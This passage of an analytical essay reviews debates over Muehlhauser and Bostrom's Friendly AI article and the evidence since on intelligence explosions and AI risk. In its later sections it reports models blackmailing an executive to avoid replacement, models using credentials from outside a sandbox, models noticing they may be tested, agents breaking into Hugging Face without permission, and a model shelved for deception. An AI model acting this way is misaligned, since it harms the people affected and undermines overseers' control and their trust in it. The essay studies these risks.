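Daley (2021), in *Two arguments against human-friendly AI*, assumes that designers can make an AI friendly to humans and argues that they shouldn't. He quotes the article's definition of Friendly AI but uses "human-friendly" more narrowly, to mean a machine that values only human interests for their own sake. He would prefer an impartial AI that considers every being that can be harmed or helped. Such an AI could still give more weight to a being with a richer mental life, provided that the being's species makes no difference in itself.

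One of Daley's arguments concerns animals that already exist. He argues that humans have responsibilities to all sentient beings their actions affect, so if they can choose which kind of AI to build, they should, other things being equal, build the one that better respects all of those beings. A human-friendly AI could, for example, exterminate bears, sharks and snakes that are dangerous to people and replace them with docile versions, which would preserve the biodiversity that people value. He adds that people tend to defer to authority, so they might copy the AI's disregard for animals.

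Daley's other argument is meant to persuade even those who care little about the animals alive today. When humans drive a species to extinction, they also prevent whatever would have evolved from it, which might have included beings morally equal or superior to humans. People can't estimate this loss, and they probably wouldn't make way for such beings if they could. An impartial superintelligence could do the calculation and act on it. Daley concludes that people ought to build one and let it decide whether humanity should continue to exist and, if so, how much freedom, privacy and property people should have. He answers the objection that people have a right to defend themselves by arguing that enough good can outweigh a right.

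The best reply to Daley is again an original one, though it starts from his own concession that his distinction disappears if Friendly AI includes a commitment to neutrality between species. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote of "human (or at least humane)" values, and in ordinary English a humane person is kind to animals too. They also wanted to leave room for moral progress, and factory farming is an obvious example of a practice that later generations may condemn. A machine that worked out what wiser people would want might find that they would want better lives for pigs and hens. Its designers would not first have to decide how to balance the interests of every species, which Daley admits would be very hard.

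However, extrapolation begins with what humans want. Animals would be safe only if people would choose, on reflection, to protect them, and nobody knows whether they would. The article doesn't discuss the interests of animals. Daley's argument from existing animals is therefore a good reason to state explicitly what "humane" covers, and people can accept that reason without expecting a superintelligence. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) argues that developers, users and regulators of AI already have some duties to sentient animals, and discusses the objection that duties to humans nearly always override them.

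The argument from future species is weaker. Humans might have descendants who are morally better than they are, and a machine that got rid of humans would prevent those descendants from existing. The argument also assumes that impartial moral facts exist and that the machine would discover them and act on them. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the machine would act on them only if its designers had given it that goal. If the designers misjudged what impartiality requires, the machine might destroy humanity because of a mistaken theory.

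### Freedom under a kind power

Daley would let a machine decide how free people should be, but Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree under any superintelligence, even one devoted to them. He criticises the Friendly AI programme in general and doesn't cite the *Think* article. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if computers got control, people might be lucky enough to become their pets.

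Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Having the power to interfere is enough for domination, so a master who never gives his slave an order still dominates the slave.

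Laws interfere with people too, but citizens can contest them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Sparrow argues that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that it must give way if it fails to convince people. Those who worry about superintelligence believe that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. If so, people could not force even a friendly superintelligence to give way, though it might ask what they wanted and listen carefully. They would have good reason to flatter it, and they would fail Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye as equals.

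Sparrow considers a machine that is certain never to want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits, but such a machine could still harm people if it wanted to. For people to be free, it would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine with the limit would count as an agent. A fixed idea of people's interests might also be wrong. He says he struggles to judge how likely superintelligence is, so he concludes only that if AI research really might produce one, people should stop the research that could lead to it.

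An original reply is that people might be less at the mercy of a machine's whims than of a king's. A king's kindness is a poor safeguard because kings change their minds. If Häggström is right, a machine with the final goal of respecting people's choices would have a strong reason to keep that goal, so its restraint would be much more reliable than a king's. It might even help people build checks on its own power. The question-answering AI on Muehlhauser and Bostrom's list of research topics would not dominate anyone if it really lacked the power to interfere.

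Extrapolated values, however, make Sparrow's objection harder to answer. Pettit wants power to follow people's interests as they actually judge them, whereas an extrapolating machine would follow what they would judge if they were wiser. If it overruled a referendum because better-informed voters would have voted the other way, it would be doing what its designers intended, but this would also be a clear case of domination. Extrapolation allows for moral progress and could bring animals within the machine's concern, but it also lets the machine set aside what people say they want.

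The article contains another possible answer in its warning about rival teams. If someone will build a superintelligence anyway, people would be better off with a kind master than an indifferent one, even though they would be unfree under both. Sparrow doesn't accept that someone will build one anyway. He thinks countries should condemn and prohibit the development of AI as they do chemical and biological weapons. His dispute with the Friendly AI programme therefore depends partly on whether governments could enforce a halt, which MIRI itself later called for.

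## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since 2014

When the *Think* article appeared, no machine could do AI research or prove a famous conjecture. Some machines now do both, so parts of the dispute can be checked against evidence.

### Will the change be sudden?

Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought machines could quickly surpass human intelligence once they were good enough to redesign themselves. Sceptics such as Hanson expect a slower change. Economists have since reduced much of this disagreement to one number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software (useful work per unit of computing) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

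Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more effort than the last. Efficiency is proportional to C^r, where C is all the research done so far, and C grows at a rate proportional to C^r. Each doubling of C takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

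Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates *r* at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. By his figures, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. The interval is too wide to show whether successive doublings of C would get faster or slower. If the first doubling took a year, the third would take about six weeks at the top of the interval and more than two years at the bottom. The other central estimates of *r* he lists range from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models.

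A high *r* isn't enough while people still do part of the research, because fast AI workers have to wait for slow human ones. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. He measures this with the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over some 60% of the work that people still had to do. His central estimate for this condition is 3.45, and anything above one meets it, though the interval again includes values too low to meet it. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an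 explosion, because he chose the input ranges only to span the published evidence.

The estimates of *r* may be too high. Some new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Companies have been enlarging their runs, so part of the apparent improvement in software comes from extra computing power, which a fixed stock of chips could not supply. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which an apparent gain of about threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold after correction. He expects the real correction to be small too.

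Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

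Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, weigh the same evidence and lean towards expecting rapid progress. The group includes senior staff at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They also calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. This would be a new form of the article's computing overhang, made up of chips that the companies bought for other purposes.

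Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to publish figures on how far the process has gone. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), its staff sorted the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had taken over each. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the models' ratings.

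According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

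A doubled pace implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability comes from both computing and algorithms, so if computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

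Others dispute the cause. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more computing for experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to have caused it. Public data also fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning.

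That explanation doesn't account for a newer acceleration at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures on how well 13 models predicted unseen text from the company's codebase. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models were measured before reinforcement learning, so some other change must be responsible, perhaps larger training runs.

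Better software seems to have mattered more than larger training runs at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Progress through software favours a sudden change, because a company can install new software much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. But Kaplan also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that it will be a bottleneck.

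Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but still expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns tasks with checkable answers. A test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports the distinction. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the two that led its capability index, on real tasks from its office, and none met its standard for employees. The argument about organisations is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a better model to help develop the next one without waiting for the rest of the economy.

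Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected self-improvement to take off after a machine matched its engineers. However, AI began to speed up its own development while it was still worse than its engineers at much of their job. This gives people some warning, but also means the process can start earlier.

Better data could narrow the disagreement about what comes next. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Davidson proposes measuring that rate properly by training this year's algorithms with last year's amount of computing and comparing the results. Only the companies can do this at the necessary scale.

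### Does almost any goal lead to taking resources?

The article's example of a harmless-sounding but fatal goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). People know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet follow why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

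The fact that Claude did not seize the world's electricity to do this is not evidence against the article. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a machine whose final goal was the proof. Claude worked on the problem under the direction of a mathematician, who could have given it a different problem. Claude also couldn't have taken over a power grid, and even a machine with the dangerous final goal would have reason to cooperate while people could still switch it off. Both sides would therefore have predicted a peaceful proof, so this outcome doesn't favour either.

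The proof weakens the article's smaller point that someone might choose an arbitrary final goal because it is easy to specify. Alpöge got his proof by assigning a task, so a mathematician who wants a theorem has little reason to build a machine whose only final goal is to prove it.

Tests of current models bear more directly on the question. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models act as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't show how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

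Some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would share their goals. The theory of convergent goals does not easily explain this, because a machine that values its own survival only as a means to some end should accept a successor that pursues the same end. The models may have been imitating how people, or machines in fiction, behave under threat. Imitation could be just as dangerous, but in a different way from the one the article describes.

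A later test measured something closer to resource-seeking. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If the drop reflects a real change, developers can greatly reduce this behaviour in current systems. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 made threats far more often when it concluded that the situation was real.

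The closest match to the article's prediction happened by accident. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Nobody had given them a malicious goal. They took the access because it helped with an assigned task, which is the pattern Bostrom described. But the task itself was hacking, so breaking into a company was a smaller departure from it than it would be for a machine working on prime numbers.

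A better experiment would give otherwise identical models many different goals, hide from them that they were being tested, and test whether more capable models took more resources whatever their goal. If they did, that would be good evidence for the article's claim. If the behaviour depended on the goal or the training, the claim would look much less general. Applying either result to a superintelligence would still require extrapolation, because a superintelligence would have options that no current model has.

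### Was early research the right answer?

Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted research to start at once, Hanson saw a case for waiting, and Sparrow would stop the development of superintelligence altogether.

When the article appeared, MIRI and FHI employed a handful of researchers. Stephen McAleese later estimated, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. The field has clearly grown enormously, even allowing for the different methods behind these counts, but that doesn't show that the early work helped.

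In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to fix ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Hanson could cite this as a reason to wait, since a problem that was hard for people in 2014 may be easy for machines in 2026. But the agents could make progress because people had already defined the faults and worked out how to measure them. Machines are worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.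 The fault that most worried Muehlhauser and Bostrom, a machine with the wrong final goal that people can no longer correct, is also much harder to measure safely than sycophancy. Showing that automated research can make up for a late start would require evidence that the agents' methods still work on the largest models and on faults that nobody has defined for them.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom saw a need for hurry mainly because they thought economic incentives favour speed over safety. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra counts against this. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company under heavy competitive pressure gave up a release because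 of the kind of fault that alignment researchers look for. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI released a successor in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users is a poor product.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is better evidence for the article. Such commitments matter most when stopping would be expensive and rivals would carry on, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that situation. The company still sets thresholds for itself, but it also judges whether it has reached them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

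Both companies now discuss shared limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own data and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. This fits the article's warning about rival teams, because a company loses less by slowing down if its competitors do the same. A clear test of the claim about incentives would be a company that stopped for a long time, at great cost, while its rivals continued. Neither OpenAI's delay nor anything Anthropic has done comes close to that.

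Ten years after giving up most of its outreach to focus on mathematics, MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the public response to ChatGPT had made it more hopeful that governments would act. Its top priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of careless or malicious hands. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, went further and argued that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, then leave alignment to those people.

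A halt would have to last a long time to serve that purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder measure, in which companies move computing power from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as MIRI's proposed agreement.

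Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed FHI in April 2024, after freezing its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later deciding not to renew the remaining contracts.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom have moved in different directions. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and later directed AI policy grants at its offshoot, Open Philanthropy. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) included licences for developing the most advanced models and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly. The *Think* article proposed no regulation of this kind.

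Bostrom has put more weight on the harm from delay. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would live for if the transition went well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people alive now, who will otherwise die of age and disease, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his models, the best course under many assumptions is to develop the technology quickly until it works, then pause briefly before using it fully. MIRI would stop much earlier and for much longer. Part of this disagreement is about how much future generations count, since Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his calculation. The rest depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much safer each extra year of research would make superintelligence, and nobody has measured either.
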